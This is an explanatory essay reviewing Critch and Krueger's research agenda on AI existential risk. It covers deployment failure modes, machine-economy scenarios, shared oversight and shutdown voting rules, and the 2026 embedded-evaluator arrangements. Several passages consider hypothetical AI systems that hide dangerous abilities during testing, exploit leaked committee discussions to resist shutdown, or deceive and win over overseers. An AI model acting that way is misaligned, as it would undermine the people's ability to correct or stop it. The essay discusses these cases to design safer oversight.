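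The same research could have helped prevent this. If it had also made the assistants easier to understand, regulators could have predicted how thousands of them would respond to a rumour and required some of them to wait. But somebody would have had to do that work before the assistants went on sale. This timing concerns Critch and Krueger because society usually learns from releasing a technology too early, but nobody can learn from a mistake that causes human extinction.

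The argument depends on step 2, because if companies would have released their systems at the same time anyway, a better single/single method would only have improved those systems. Critch and Krueger think that such methods could make competing developers more willing to deploy, which would worsen a development race. In one precedent, OpenAI made ChatGPT, which it released to the public in 2022, using training on human feedback, the approach of the 2018 agenda that Krueger co-wrote with Leike. Research on serving a single user therefore helped create a product for millions of users, but it is much harder to say how long companies would have waited without that research.

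Three kinds of evidence would show whether the whole chain is operating. Researchers could check company records to see whether a safety result had led a company to release a system earlier or more widely. They could also run two versions of an assistant, one more reliable than the other, each in a simulated economy with one, ten and a thousand copies serving different people. Critch and Krueger's argument would gain support if the more reliable version did better alone but many copies together caused harm that single-user tests had not predicted. It would lose support if making each assistant more reliable also removed most of the harm at every scale. Finally, investigators of real accidents could record how often every system involved had passed its own tests and done what its owner wanted.

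The flash crash is evidence for steps 3 to 5, but the programs were simple and no advance in AI safety had brought them to market. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to step 4 but provides little evidence about step 2, because it began in one company's own test. Evidence about step 2 would have to come mainly from the developers, since only they know why they released a system when they did.

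## How a catastrophe could happen, with or without a responsible developer

What developers know and intend when they release a system is also the basis on which Critch and Krueger classify the ways that unsurvivable AI could come into use. They use a decision tree of four questions about the people who built the technology:

1. Was a single team primarily responsible for developing it? If not, the case is one of uncoordinated development.
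2. If so, did the team recognise beforehand that the technology was or would become prepotent? If not, the case is one of unrecognised prepotence.
3. If so, did the team recognise that humans could not survive it? If not, the case is one of unrecognised misalignment.
4. If so, did the team agree to the deployment? If not, the deployment was involuntary. Otherwise it was voluntary.

A team that underestimates its system's power has designed its safety measures for a weaker system, so it will probably also be wrong about whether humans can survive the system. The tree classifies this case as unrecognised prepotence because the question about prepotence comes before the one about survival.

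### When one team is responsible

Developers can fail to recognise prepotence because a system's effects depend on how many people use it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a later classification of risks to society, gives a mild example. If a chatbot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, that person gets a relaxing walk, but a million copies giving the same advice create a terrible crowd.

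Selection can also hide a system's abilities. Suppose 100 versions of a program have some dangerous ability, and 95 display it during testing. If the developers discard those 95, they are left with the five dangerous versions that did not reveal it. This can happen even if none of the programs intends to deceive.

In a case of unrecognised misalignment, the developers know that nobody will be able to stop their system. They plan to use it to improve the world permanently, but they overestimate how well it will protect what humans need. Critch summarised this for the Future of Life Institute as trying to take over the world and accidentally destroying it. He thinks this risk leads people to concentrate on single/single alignment, because anyone with such a plan needs above all a system that does what they want.

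In Critch's example of involuntary deployment, a laboratory builds dangerous systems for cyberattacks to learn how to defend against them, and then one of them breaks out or hackers steal it. Voluntary deployment requires a team that knows the danger and goes ahead anyway. Its members might not care whether humanity survives, or they might have been persuaded by a confusing moral argument, perhaps one that an AI system produced. A military group might hope to threaten its enemies with the technology while keeping it under control. Critch found deliberate destruction less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

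These distinctions are useful because the cases call for different precautions. Better security could keep thieves out of the laboratory, but it would not help a team that wrongly believes its system is safe to release.

### Uncoordinated development

Uncoordinated development covers most of the risks that Critch considers most likely. He said they are hard to define and that he didn't know how to solve them. In the report's example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks an important cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent.

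Nobody has tried to make the resulting system safe for humanity, so by the Human Fragility Argument it is relatively likely to be unsurvivable. Some people in each group may have foreseen the danger, but each group had incentives to continue. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because it benefits their own economies.

Suppose an inspector had asked both groups a week earlier whether their systems were aligned. Group A could have said truthfully that its system did what the group wanted. Group B could have said that it had only an algorithm, which pursues no goal until someone runs it. Both answers would have been reassuring, because the danger came from a combination that neither group had built or tested. To discover the danger, the inspector would have had to ask what Group A's system could become with the help of anything other people might publish.

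However, one could blame Group A for letting a powerful system add to its own abilities without approval. If that makes Group A primarily responsible, the example becomes a case of unrecognised prepotence. Critch and Krueger are inconsistent here, since they write "primarily" responsible in their decision tree but "solely" responsible in their description of uncoordinated development. Hardly any software has only one source, so requiring sole responsibility would class almost every disaster as uncoordinated development.

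It is easier to lose track of who is responsible when companies build on one another's services. Critch imagined OpenAI summarising thousands of customer emails for Microsoft, whose developers then use the summaries to decide what to fix. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summaries and Microsoft for the product, but nobody is responsible for the system as a whole. Critch expected commercial incentives to leave this kind of problem neglected even ten or twenty years later.

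*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers how such arrangements could produce a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability comes from a network of agents with complementary skills. For example, several agents together might produce a financial analysis report that none could produce alone. The paper suggests that standard communication protocols may matter as much as the agents' own skills. If agents remained expensive to deploy, the network would stay sparse and the risk would come later.

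*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that an operator could tip a group of agents into coordinated behaviour just by improving how they communicate. None of the agents would have changed, so tests of each agent's abilities would not detect the difference. This applies to real AI only if real groups of agents behave like those in the model, and the resulting collective ability may fall far short of prepotence. An operator who makes the improvement alone may be responsible for the result, but perhaps no company is responsible when a dozen each improve part of the network.

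### AI pollution

Critch and Krueger think that preventing uncoordinated development would require careful and widely respected assessments of publicly available algorithms and hardware, and of what people could make by combining them. Otherwise the world could accumulate "AI pollution", which might eventually lead to or amount to unsurvivable AI.

As with ordinary pollution such as smoke, each contribution may be too small for anyone to feel responsible for the total. But smoke usually does some harm long before it becomes catastrophic, which gives people a warning, whereas a collection of algorithms might do no harm until someone publishes the last missing piece. The algorithms would also be very hard to remove, since people can keep copies after their authors withdraw them.

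The assessments would be difficult too. A hundred published algorithms can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody could test every combination thoroughly. Assessors would have to work out which ones deserved attention, which might require knowing almost as much as someone who could build the dangerous system. Publishing their findings might also show other people what to combine.

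### Four social conditions that raise the risks

Critch and Krueger list four social conditions that would make the disasters in the decision tree more likely: development races, economic displacement, human enfeeblement and impaired public discussion. They do not claim the list is complete.

In an unsafe development race, two teams compete for wealth or power by taking risks that society would consider irresponsible. Both may understand the danger, but a team that spends more on safety could lose to one that spends less. A race increases all five risks in the tree. Hurried teams are more likely to overlook dangers, fail to coordinate and neglect security. A military group that was losing might also deploy a dangerous system out of desperation.

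Human enfeeblement means that people become physically or mentally weaker because of AI's assistance or interference. They might then mismanage dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them, including some unrelated to AI. Critch and Krueger recommended monitoring physical health and abilities such as attention, literacy, numeracy and working memory. They noted that much of the research on how technology affects health was observational, which makes causes hard to identify. If people who spend all day online are unwell, their time online could be a cause or a result. The randomised trials in which people lost an AI assistant and then did worse at fractions avoid this problem, but they can't show effects over generations.

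Public discussion of extinction risk could deteriorate if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, or if opinions divide along party lines, as they have on climate change. Researchers might also stop sharing ideas for fear of spreading dangerous information, and films might make the subject seem like entertainment. Avoiding one of these problems can make another worse. For example, Critch and Krueger cite evidence that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. Poor discussion would also weaken other safeguards, since human overseers add little protection if they feel uncomfortable reporting an unprecedented danger. Critch and Krueger propose no technical research on this problem but think social science might help.

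### The machine economy

Economic displacement is when AI systems take over so much of the economy that most people have no power to bid for the survival of their species. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thought one wave of unemployment could remove all human leverage, though many people who think about extinction regard unemployment as a mundane problem because every generation loses some jobs to technology. In the extreme case he described, AI systems hold board meetings every five seconds, and people can only hope that the economy doesn't use up the oxygen or cool the Earth by 30 degrees to make supercomputers run faster.

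The report's scenario has six steps:

1. Idealistic people set up autonomous companies to make industries such as finance and manufacturing more efficient or transparent.
2. These companies replace human institutions and spread into mining, oil drilling and forestry, so they can supply one another with raw materials.
3. Some combination of them becomes able to sustain and expand an economy without humans.
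4. The companies no longer need to trade with humans, who therefore lose their bargaining power.
5. Humans cannot stop the machine economy, so it is prepotent, although no one in particular built it.
6. Its use of resources and its waste go unchecked until humans cannot survive.

Critch and Krueger assume steps 1 to 3 without arguing that they are likely. Critch and Russell later gave a motive for these steps in a story called "The Production Web". In the story, companies that keep human workers are slower and more expensive, so they fail or automate. Automated companies also prefer to trade with one another because they can complete deals faster. This explains why companies might want to automate everything, but the story still assumes that machines could do almost every job.

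Critch had already published three versions of the story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one, companies automate management first. In another, they automate engineering first, and in the third, banks automate themselves to keep up. All three end in extinction, because competition drives the process no matter which company takes each step.

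Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler rejoins them. It may even be easier to keep one person from going by persuading the whole group to change its plans than by persuading that person alone. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company might not prevent the disaster, since others could take its place. The three versions make this easy to imagine, but because Critch wrote the same ending for each, they can't show that the outcome in a real economy would depend so little on its starting point.

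Step 4 largely follows from step 3, since companies that can get everything they need elsewhere have no commercial reason to please humans. Step 5 is much weaker, because people may still have laws, armies and control of the power supply after losing their bargaining power in trade. Critch and Krueger attribute the argument for this step to a 1951 text by the computer scientist Alan Turing, but the passage they quote predicts that thinking machines will surpass human abilities and take control, and does not mention trade.

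Step 6 relies on the Human Fragility Argument. Critch and Krueger allow for an exception in which the leading companies coordinate to give humans something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce.

### Human ownership and taxation

The strongest economic objection to the scenario is that people who earn no wages can still own property. People could own shares in the autonomous companies, and governments could tax the companies. If the machine economy grew to a hundred times the size of today's world economy, a 1% tax on it would raise as much as the whole world now produces. People could live on that money and use it to pay for clean air and farmland. Many retired people already live on investments and pensions without losing their influence over the economy.

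But shares and tax laws protect people only if someone can enforce them. In Critch's third version, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Countries with looser rules then attract more business, so stricter countries must relax theirs or lose influence. By the time people want to shut the companies down, people depend on the companies to survive, and governments see no way to close them without civil war.

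Critch and Russell compare this to the oil industry, which humans built but now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and so have to keep protecting the trees.

Wealth doesn't necessarily protect people from externalities either. Dividends could rise every year while companies used up the oxygen in the atmosphere. A shareholder could tell one company to stop, but would still suffocate if the others carried on. People would need governments that could impose limits on all the companies.

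Unemployment alone would therefore not make a machine economy prepotent. Courts, tax authorities and environmental regulators would also have to fail. Critch and Krueger do not argue that they would, and the later stories describe how they could fail without showing that they are likely to. The historical comparisons are also mixed. Critch and Russell say that the tobacco industry also resisted regulation for many years, but many governments eventually restricted smoking.

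For this reason, a decline in governments' ability to tax automated companies and limit their pollution may be a better warning sign than a rise in unemployment. Critch and Russell want institutions to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call the "algorithmic economy".

It is also unclear whether their production web ever becomes prepotent. They write that people are unable to stop the companies, but near the end humanity still has to decide when and how to shut them down. In the best case, humanity succeeds and then endures decades of hardship and possibly famine. If a united humanity could shut the companies down, the web is not prepotent.

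### Is the decision tree exhaustive?

Each question in the decision tree has a yes or no answer, so every deployment of unsurvivable AI must fall into one of the five categories. Critch and Russell point out that a useless classification can also be exhaustive, such as one based on whether the day of the month is a prime number.

Their own tree covers harm to society in general and has six types. They describe the first, diffusion of responsibility, as a hedge in case the other five are not exhaustive. Uncoordinated development is a similar catch-all in the 2020 tree, covering every case in which the questions about "the team" make no sense. The category that worries Critch most is therefore also the least informative, because it establishes that no single team was responsible but not what went wrong.

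The categories are also hard to separate. Critch and Krueger consider a war between AI systems that makes the Earth unsurvivable. If warring teams developed the systems, they classify the war as uncoordinated development and count all the systems together as one unsurvivable system. If one team recognised that its involvement would make the war unsurvivable, they say it could be voluntary deployment. If the developers did not expect or intend the war or its intensity, it could be unrecognised prepotence, unrecognised misalignment or involuntary deployment.

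Different wars can belong in different categories, but classifying the outcome as voluntary deployment conflicts with the tree. If no single team was primarily responsible, the classification ends at the first question, regardless of what any team knew. To reach voluntary deployment, one has to hold the team that knew of the danger primarily responsible because it knew, which makes the answer to the first question depend on the answers to later ones.

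Involuntary deployment causes a similar problem, because Critch and Krueger include cases where unintended events make a system unsurvivable after release. If the developers did not foresee this, the case should already have been settled at the second or third question. If they foresaw it and released the system anyway, it is doubtful that the deployment was involuntary.

One solution would be to answer all the questions for every team involved. An investigator might find that one side in the war knew the fighting could make the Earth unsurvivable and the other did not. This would show which precautions each side had needed, though it would not produce a single label.

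To address wars between AI systems, Critch and Krueger suggest "peacekeeping" systems that would detect violent conflicts and enforce peace. They also suggest alerting developers to such conflicts so that the developers can recall their systems, but developers at war with each other are unlikely to be willing. Peace between the systems could be dangerous too, since an unexpected coalition of AI systems might take power away from humans. If the relationships between powerful systems proved too complex to make safe, Critch and Krueger think researchers could advise humanity to build at most one very powerful system, or none if people could not share it.

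## Several stakeholders sharing one AI system

If people built only one very powerful AI system, many of them would want a say in what it did. Critch and Krueger call sharing one system like this multi/single delegation, and they think it could lower the risk of extinction for two reasons.

Sharing an AI system could reduce the pressure on developers to race. A developer that expects no influence over a rival's system has a reason to build its own first, even if it must sacrifice some safety. If both developers can direct the same system, each has less to gain from winning the race.

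Sharing a system could also limit the risks each party takes. Suppose one group would accept a small chance of human extinction to advance its political programme. A second group that doesn't care about the programme but would die in the same catastrophe would veto the plan if it could. This works less well if the groups trade approvals. If each has a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and they agree to approve each other's projects, both face a risk of about 2%.

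Critch and Krueger set four objectives for research on AI with many stakeholders:

- Make it easier for different parties to govern powerful AI together, by exchanging reliable information and commitments, where this works better than governing it separately.
- Make joint oversight easy and attractive enough that companies and governments feel much less pressure to race.
- Restrain the risks that only one party would take, while still letting the group take risks that nearly everyone accepts.
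- Develop "existential safety systems", which are organisations of people, machines or both that exist mainly to protect humanity.

An existential safety system might warn governments that some group would soon be able to build a destructive technology, or send shutdown commands to dangerous AI. An organisation that controlled such a system could abuse these powers, so many countries would demand a part in running it. If they could not agree on terms, perhaps nobody would build the system.

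Critch and Krueger list four ways collaboration can cause harm. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together (fragility). Their operations can become entangled and produce unexpected errors (interference). Partners can gain too much power over competitors or the public (collusion), which is why antitrust law may forbid some of the agreements that would slow a race. Members of a group can also adjust their beliefs to match the prevailing opinion (groupthink). A larger committee may also act more slowly, and each member may assume someone else is dealing with a danger they all know about. Critch and Krueger don't claim to know when joint governance is safer than separate governance.

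### When stakeholders disagree about the facts

People who want the same outcome may still disagree about how to get it. Critch and Krueger propose research on services that help settle such disagreements (Direction 23). For example, two developers might each think that their approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted service helped them agree on who would probably win a race, they could merge their projects and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

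Some theory suggests this is possible. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. Scott Aaronson later described a procedure that brings them within a margin ε of agreement after they exchange about 1/ε² bits of information, or roughly 100 bits for a margin of ten percentage points. But real people start from different assumptions, and a service that pressed them too hard to agree could produce groupthink.

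Direction 24 covers research on plans that all stakeholders will accept even when discussion can't resolve their disagreements. The usual standard is Pareto optimality, which means that no other plan would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another, where each stakeholder judges by their own beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if everyone has the same beliefs, such a plan maximises a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the stakeholders' utilities, which are numbers for how much each of them values an outcome.

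Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. In their model, the stakeholders choose a plan in advance, and the system later makes a series of observations h. The plan is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights wᵢ for which the system always chooses the action that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ × Pᵢ(h) × Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h]

Here Pᵢ(h) is the probability stakeholder i assigned in advance to those observations, given the system's actions so far. Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h] is the utility stakeholder i would expect from the action after seeing the observations. Influence therefore shifts towards the stakeholders who predicted the observations better.

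The proof treats the stakeholders' disagreement as if it were the system's own uncertainty. Because the stakeholders could choose between plans by lottery, any Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of each stakeholder's expected utility under their own beliefs. For two people, Ana and Ben, this sum equals the expected score in a single gamble. A weighted coin decides at the start whether the world works as Ana believes, with her utility as the score, or as Ben believes, with his. The system never sees the coin, but each observation is evidence of how it landed. By Bayes' rule, the person who thought the observation more likely gains weight.

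Suppose Ana is 90% sure that an ordinary coin will land heads, and Ben is 90% sure of tails. They start with equal weights, and the system will divide a cake between them after the toss. Each values cake in proportion to how much they get. If the coin lands heads, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the system gives her the whole cake. If it lands tails, Ben gets the whole cake. Before the toss, each expects 0.9 of the cake, compared with 0.5 from an even split.

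In Critch and Russell's example, two people disagree about the colour of a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to each person, and the whole cake is worth 30. Each is 90% sure of being right, so betting the whole cake on its colour is worth 27 to each in expectation, against 20 for sharing. No fixed weights can produce this bet, because the system would always split the cake if the weights were roughly equal and always give it to the same person if they were very unequal. The bet also depends on the disagreement being large enough. If each person were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18, and the system would split the cake.

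The gain exists only in the stakeholders' expectations. Ana and Ben together expect 1.8 cakes, although there is only one. An outsider who thought both colours equally likely would value the bet at 15 for each of them, which is worse than sharing. A plan can therefore be Pareto-optimal by each stakeholder's own beliefs and still look foolish to an outsider.

The theorem also assumes that the stakeholders know one another's beliefs and have finished adjusting their own in response. Otherwise they may have a reason to lie. In the coin example, Ana might still be 90% sure of heads while Ben really thinks heads is 60% likely. If he says so, the system will give him the cake only on tails, so he expects 0.4 of it. If he claims to be 95% sure of heads, he gets the cake on heads instead and expects 0.6. Critch and Krueger therefore want methods that leave people with no regrets about sharing honest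 information, as some auctions do for honest bidders.

### Whether the loser would honour the deal

Ben might accept losing a cake, but he would have much more reason to break the agreement if the system ran a power grid or an army and had started to serve mainly Ana. The shift could also continue with further observations. If Ana gave a 60% probability to each of ten events that then happened, and Ben gave each 40%, her influence relative to his would grow by a factor of about 58.

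Critch and Russell say that such contracts could lead to more successful negotiations only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled. Their model gives the parties no opportunity to back out, since the system carries out the plan, and they leave the case of stakeholders who keep some active control to future work. But a country that had lost most of its influence could withdraw its engineers, build a rival system or attack the shared one, and the agreement might then lead to the race it was supposed to prevent.

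Limiting how much anyone can lose might make the deal last longer. If the loser always kept a quarter of the cake, each person in the coin example would expect 0.7 of it. That is less than 0.9 but better than an even split, and the loser would have a share to protect.

Some disagreements about extinction cannot become bets. If Ana thinks a system will kill everyone and Ben thinks it is safe, a bet could not reward Ana for being right, because she would be dead. They would have to bet on earlier warning signs and agree beforehand on what counts as one.

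Critch and Krueger also worry that people will have less incentive to find out the truth if they can make plans without settling their disagreements. The 2017 rule partly addresses this concern, because people who expect to lose influence through bad predictions have a reason to check their beliefs before they agree to a plan.

### Combining many people's preferences

Developers already combine the preferences of many people when they train AI on human feedback. Typically, paid annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), this process resolves disagreement between annotators only implicitly, and developers rarely use methods from social choice theory to resolve it.

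Suppose that 51 of 100 annotators prefer blunt answers and 49 prefer gentle ones. The reward model will score blunt answers slightly higher, and a system that maximises the score will be blunt every time. The annotators' comparisons don't record whether the 49 cared much more than the 51. The annotators may also not be representative of the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a system trained on their pooled answers follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

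Researchers have proposed more explicit rules. One is to do as well as possible for whichever group the system serves worst, and another is to give different people different versions of the system. The second suits a personal assistant but doesn't work when everyone has to live with the same decision, as with the residents who share a heating program.

An explicit rule can also encourage people to exaggerate. If the heating program averages everyone's preferred temperature, a resident who wants 20°C may ask for 30°C to pull the average up. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies which rules resist this. Its main example is "random dictatorship", in which the system picks one person at random and does what that person asked. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if the system picks them, and then they want it to be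 accurate.

Random dictatorship would be a terrible way to control a system that could cause extinction. If one stakeholder in a hundred were willing to gamble with humanity's survival, that stakeholder would have a 1% chance of making the decision. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should first set a floor of non-negotiable objectives, even though this excludes many things that people actually want. Human survival is an obvious candidate for the floor, but people would still have to combine their preferences to agree on what else belongs there.

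AI may also help people agree with one another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes systems that mediate discussions or help a group find positions its members share. This work is close to Direction 23 and has the same danger, because research on how people change their minds can also help someone manipulate them.

### Private meetings and predictable committees

A committee that oversees a powerful system needs to be able to discuss it in private (Direction 21). Suppose one member suspects the system is misaligned and wants to propose shutting it down. If the proposal fails and the system learns of it, the system might make a later shutdown harder, so the member may say nothing.

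Locked rooms and good computer security are the obvious ways to keep discussions private. In case information leaks anyway, Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system so that private discussions do not affect its behaviour even if it sees them. They would adapt methods that researchers developed to keep characteristics such as race from influencing an algorithm's decisions. However, nobody may notice the leaks if the system doesn't act on them, so if the safeguard later failed, the system would have many secrets it could use.

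Critch and Krueger also propose that a system should model how its committee deliberates (Direction 22). Committees give incomplete instructions, and the system could fill in the details by predicting what the members would decide in a much longer meeting. It could also predict which risks they would reject on closer examination, or whether a member was likely to leave and build a competing system. To make these predictions, researchers could fit an existing model of negotiation among several agents to the committee's past behaviour.

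The two directions conflict, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge. A system that predicts meetings well may not need a leak to learn that somebody has proposed a shutdown. It could infer this from a few unusually cautious instructions, and it could use the same model to work out which member would be easiest to win over.

One compromise would be to let the system model the committee's views about its tasks but not about the system itself. For example, a committee for an electricity network could let the system predict how members would weigh cost against reliability, but forbid it to predict whether they were about to replace the system. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because members who distrust the system will also give it different tasks. For a very powerful system, the safer choice may be to accept that its guesses will be less helpful and have the committee write longer instructions.

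### Who can shut the system down

The committee also has to decide who can stop the system when something goes wrong. Critch and Krueger say some systems might require every stakeholder to agree to a shutdown, while others might let any one stakeholder order it.

Suppose five overseers check a system independently. Each has an 80% chance of noticing a fault if there is one, and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm if there is none.

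| Votes needed to stop the system | Faults stopped | False stops when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | less than 0.0001% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | less than 0.0001% |

If any one of the five overseers can stop the system, the group almost never misses a fault, but with weekly checks it would stop a healthy system about five times a year. If all five must agree, false stops almost never happen, but the group fails to stop the system for two out of three faults. Requiring two votes looks best for many purposes, since it stops the system for more than 99% of faults and causes a false stop only about once every five years.

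The right number of votes needed to stop the system depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missed fault could kill everyone and a false stop would only lose a day's work, one vote should be enough. But a false stop could also kill people if the system runs hospitals or supplies food. Critch and Krueger see this as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm.

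The most doubtful assumption is that the overseers are independent. If all five rely on the same monitoring screen, and it fails to show 20% of faults, they will stop only 80% of faults under any of the rules. Groupthink could have a similar effect if they discuss their suspicions before they vote. Overseers with different instruments and employers are therefore more useful than extra overseers who share the same information.

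A system that could deceive or persuade its overseers would change the comparison further. To keep running, it would have to win over only one of the five if they all had to agree to stop it, but all five if any one of them could stop it.

A single overseer who can stop an important system can also threaten to stop it. Critch and Krueger would give this power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would probably make it revocable if abuse is suspected. But if a majority can revoke the power at any time, they can prevent an overseer who has noticed a real fault from stopping the system. A committee could instead let any member pause the system and require a majority to restart it. Carrying out a threat would then cause only a short interruption, and the other members would still hear a warning before deciding whether to restart.

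Direction 25 is research on building shared control into the AI system itself. The simplest version is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Developers might also divide a trained system into parts held by different stakeholders, so that it couldn't run without every part. Critch and Krueger imagine an Alpha Institute that fears what a Beta Institute might do with a new technology. Each gives the other some control over its own use of the technology, so neither has to trust the other's judgement completely.

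These mechanisms would also give bargaining power to someone who loses a bet like Ben's. If Ben could stop the shared system, he could refuse to restart it until Ana gave back some of her influence. Designers of a shared system therefore cannot decide who may stop it separately from how influence will shift.

### The evaluators of 2026

A recent experiment in shared oversight began in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary document at the White House promising to work with an independent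 auditor or evaluator.

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work. The evaluators would then face the same difficulty as a committee that can't meet in private, except that the people listening would be those under review.

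Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

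OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce and Goodfire will study OpenAI's alignment tests and the internal workings of its models. Apollo can publish material based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused.

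Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve assessment team members and choose which staff they speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but argued they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

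Financial ties are another problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

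Even METR's access to Anthropic is not shared control in Critch and Krueger's sense. It helps outsiders comprehend the AI systems, but METR can't instruct them or shut them down. If its staff found a dangerous fault, they could report it, but they would depend on Anthropic or the public to respond. The prospect of such a report could still discourage a company from taking risks it would be embarrassed to explain, though not if the company was willing to be criticised.

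The closest real parallel to the Alpha and Beta Institutes came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests had identified several areas where its own models could improve, but neither company could stop the other from releasing a model. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk. Such an agency would have the authority that a company's evaluators lack.

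## Many stakeholders with many AI systems

An agency that could block dangerous models would have to oversee many developers, each running its own AI systems. Critch and Krueger treat such outside oversight as part of multi/multi delegation.

A new difficulty arises when an AI system affects people who have their own AI systems but can neither instruct this one nor see how it works. Suppose a fruit grower sprays pesticide with drones, and her neighbour uses another company's AI to manage his beehives. They could agree on which days to spray, and their machines could follow a protocol that prevents collisions. A drone could comply with both arrangements and still poison the bees if the wind changed. Critch and Krueger expect some interactions to cross property lines and state borders in this way. They think combining the methods people use with one another and the methods machines use with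 one another may not be enough.

The beekeeper also has good reason to learn how the drones decide when to spray, but the grower may want to keep her business private. If she allows him only one inspection, he must choose his questions well. Critch and Krueger propose four research directions for such situations, one on comprehension, one on instruction and two on control.

### Capacity oversight criteria

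Direction 26 is research on which resources a group would need to develop a prepotent AI system, and which would be enough. The resources might be data, processing power or communication bandwidth. Governments could then make any group with those resources register and accept audits. Some American farming regulations similarly apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage.

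Critch and Krueger don't take sides on how much regulation AI needs in general, but they think people who disagree about that could still agree that a group able to build and deploy a prepotent system needs outside oversight. That agreement might make worldwide limits possible. They want society to distinguish between computing activities that are obviously safe, those that need precautions by the developer, those that need an outside regulator, and those that nobody should be allowed to do.

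Building prepotent systems to find these boundaries would be unsafe, so Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, where researchers can measure how much processing power or memory a program needs to beat a human or another program. Researchers could then study what happens when one player learns much faster than the other. Applying the results to models of human thinking might let them predict how fast a system would have to learn before society could no longer adapt to it. Eventually they would want a theory they could use to predict which of two systems would dominate, without having the systems compete.

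Society differs greatly from a game. A game has fixed rules, whereas people who are losing to an AI system can change the rules, form alliances or cut off its electricity. The experiments could also be dangerous, because selecting systems that dominate their opponents might favour the tendencies that lead to prepotence. If researchers published a list of sufficient resources, malicious people would know what to acquire.

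### Relative prepotence

The same theory could be used to compare two groups of people. One group is relatively prepotent with respect to another if its technology lets it dominate that group as a prepotent system would dominate humanity. Suppose a country uses AI to take control of a river, and the country downstream can't stop or reverse this. The upstream country is then relatively prepotent with respect to the downstream one, even though the AI system itself isn't prepotent, because the people upstream could still switch it off.

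Critch and Krueger suggest that a treaty could forbid technologies that make one group relatively prepotent. Research on this could be useful long before any AI system threatened humanity as a whole.

Prepotence needs a more exact definition before anyone could write it into a treaty. If two countries can each devastate the other irreversibly, each can do something the other can't stop, yet neither dominates. Critch and Krueger seem to have dominance in mind, since they also describe prepotence as "competitive dominance over humanity as a whole". A treaty would also have to separate the effect of AI from older inequalities, because many small countries could not stop a powerful neighbour even if it had no AI.

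### The thresholds now in law

Governments have since adopted limits that resemble those in Direction 26. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with numbers.

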